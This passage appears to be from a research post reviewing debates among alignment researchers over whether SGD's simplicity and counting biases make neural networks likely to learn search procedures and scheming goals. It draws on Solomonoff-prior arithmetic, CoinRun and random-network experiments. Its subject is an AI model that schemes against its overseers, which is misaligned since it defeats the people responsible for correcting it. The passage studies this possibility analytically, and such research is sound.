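Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted algorithms instead of functions, since many algorithms can compute the same function. He gave the example of data points on a straight line. A great many programs continue the line, including the shortest such program with any amount of useless code added. Counting functions would give only one way to continue the line and countless ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere.

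Another commenter put numbers on the argument by comparing a network to a program file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of the training data takes up half the file, the other 4 million bits can have any values, so there are about 2^4,000,000 such files. If a general procedure needs only 8,000 bits (an illustrative figure), the rest can vary in 2^7,992,000 ways. Files with the procedure then outnumber files with the table by a factor of about 2^3,992,000, so counting can predict generalization.

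More generally, if each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a random program begins with a particular K-bit procedure with probability

2^(−K)

This is the basis of the Solomonoff prior, a theoretical ideal that gives shorter programs more weight. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, concluded in a comment on the post that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to vary.

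Belrose responded that giving more weight to short programs is a substantial assumption and has little to do with neural networks. SGD adjusts the parameters of one circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs or circuits of different lengths. Hubinger answered that he could easily adapt the calculation to algorithms of fixed size, and that he had used program length only as a convenient illustration. He called it "clearly egregiously wrong" about neural networks in some respects. He was happy to count parameter settings, but thought nobody understood them well enough to do so effectively.

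Belrose pointed out that Gaussian processes already describe which functions very wide random networks compute, and challenged Hubinger to use them to make his argument. Hubinger liked the idea but said it was hard to connect such low-level mathematics to properties like deception. Belrose also argued that the result no longer depends on the principle of indifference if parameter settings are weighted by how likely they are at initialization. Whether more settings lead to one kind of behavior than another is then an empirical question.

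Each side is partly right about overfitting. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random networks agree, which suggests that counting parameter settings can predict generalization, as Hubinger held. But researchers had to measure the count, as Belrose held, and program length alone would have given some wrong answers, such as for parity in transformers. Those experiments measured simple functions on small tasks, so they don't show whether parameter settings that implement search are common or rare.

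### What the absence of overfitting rules out

Carlsmith compared the parody to guessing where a man called Bob went for dinner in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should give a Chinese restaurant a high probability. Suppose Bob played golf last week, when he could have chosen among 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room. Counting the options would have given the wrong answer about that outing, but this is little reason to change the guess about dinner.

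In the same way, Carlsmith argued, it could have been reasonable to expect overfitting before anyone had evidence. The absence of overfitting supports a conclusion about another behavior only if SGD favors some property that networks with that behavior have or lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but whether simplicity favors the behavior is the point in dispute. This argument seems right, and it applies equally to search. Generalization to new addition problems shows that SGD favors useful properties, but a network could have those properties whether it uses a search procedure, a fixed algorithm or a collection of heuristics.

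Belrose and Pope also parodied the argument from simplicity. They argued that a preference for simplicity should lead to overfitting, because an overfitted network can return a constant for every input outside its training set, and a constant is simpler than a sum. Carlsmith replied that fitting the training data and then switching to a very different function isn't simple. The addition example supports him. To return a constant everywhere else, a function has to record which 992 of the 100 million pairs were in the training set. If the pairs were picked at random, that takes about 18,000 bits, far more than the schoolbook procedure takes. So this parody fails, although the one about counting functions succeeds.

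A later reviewer of the post cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in CoinRun. When the coin was always at the right end of the level, the agent learned to go right and ignored the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. Many strange rules would also have matched those few episodes, but the agent learned to go to the coin. Byrnes replied that CoinRun agents were far too limited to scheme, so their good behavior is little evidence about systems that could. The experiment is still good evidence that SGD avoids arbitrary rules, though the first result shows that it can arrive at a simple rule other than the intended one.

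### Which simplicity networks favor

*Scheming AIs* separates two meanings of simplicity that people making the argument for learned search tend to conflate. Carlsmith calls the first re-writing simplicity and measures it by the length of the program someone would write, in Python for example, to do what the network does. Parameter simplicity is measured roughly by how many parameters the network uses to do it. A search loop can be written as a short program, but a feed-forward network may need many parameters to implement one.

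Carlsmith's preferred reason for expecting SGD to favor parameter simplicity is that using fewer parameters for one job leaves more for other jobs that improve performance. This pressure comes from limited capacity, so it would be weak in Inception and stronger in a large language model.

The effect of saving parameters depends on how strongly training favors simpler solutions, and an inductive bias can favor them far more strongly than a capacity limit does. Carlsmith estimates how much a model with a trillion parameters could save by having a simpler goal. If the model has concepts for 2⁵⁰ possible goals, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them, so at one parameter per bit it saves at most 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of its capacity, so limited capacity would hardly favor the simpler goal. But if every extra bit halved the probability of a solution, as in the Solomonoff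 prior, 50 extra bits would make a solution about 10¹⁵ times less likely.

Two forum commenters disagreed over what the random-network experiments by Teney and colleagues imply for mesa-optimizers. One took the experiments as evidence against mesa-optimizers, reasoning that architectures that generalize well favor functions about as complex as the one they need to learn, not the simplest functions possible. On this reading, there is no particular reason for training to produce an optimizer if the training data don't describe one.

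The other commenter replied that an architecture only has to give simpler fits more volume in parameter space. Training would then find a fit of complexity 1 if there is one, otherwise a fit of complexity 2, and so on. This would favor general algorithms, including mesa-optimizers, over memorized answers. They added that the training set usually takes far more bits to describe than many mesa-optimizers, so complexity is hardly an argument against optimizers. However, they also thought that the relevant kind of simplicity, measured by the local learning coefficient, seemed to combine program length with speed, and a preference for fast programs works against search.

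The experiments can't show which of these readings is right, because Teney and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's outputs, not of the procedure that produced them. A search routine and a set of heuristics that give the same outputs would get the same complexity score.

Belrose and Pope give two reasons why SGD's biases might work against scheming, and both would also apply to search. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, and deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which makes long chains of reasoning hard to implement. But these biases can't be absolute, since networks can fit random labels and the Sokoban agent learned to plan.

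Hubinger's conclusion therefore requires that networks favor the kind of simplicity search procedures have, even when search takes many weights or many steps. The opposite conclusion requires that networks favor a different kind, such as smoothness or speed, strongly enough to outweigh whatever search adds to performance. Researchers could test both premises by taking networks that play a game equally well, some by searching and some by heuristics, and comparing the share of parameter settings that produce each kind.
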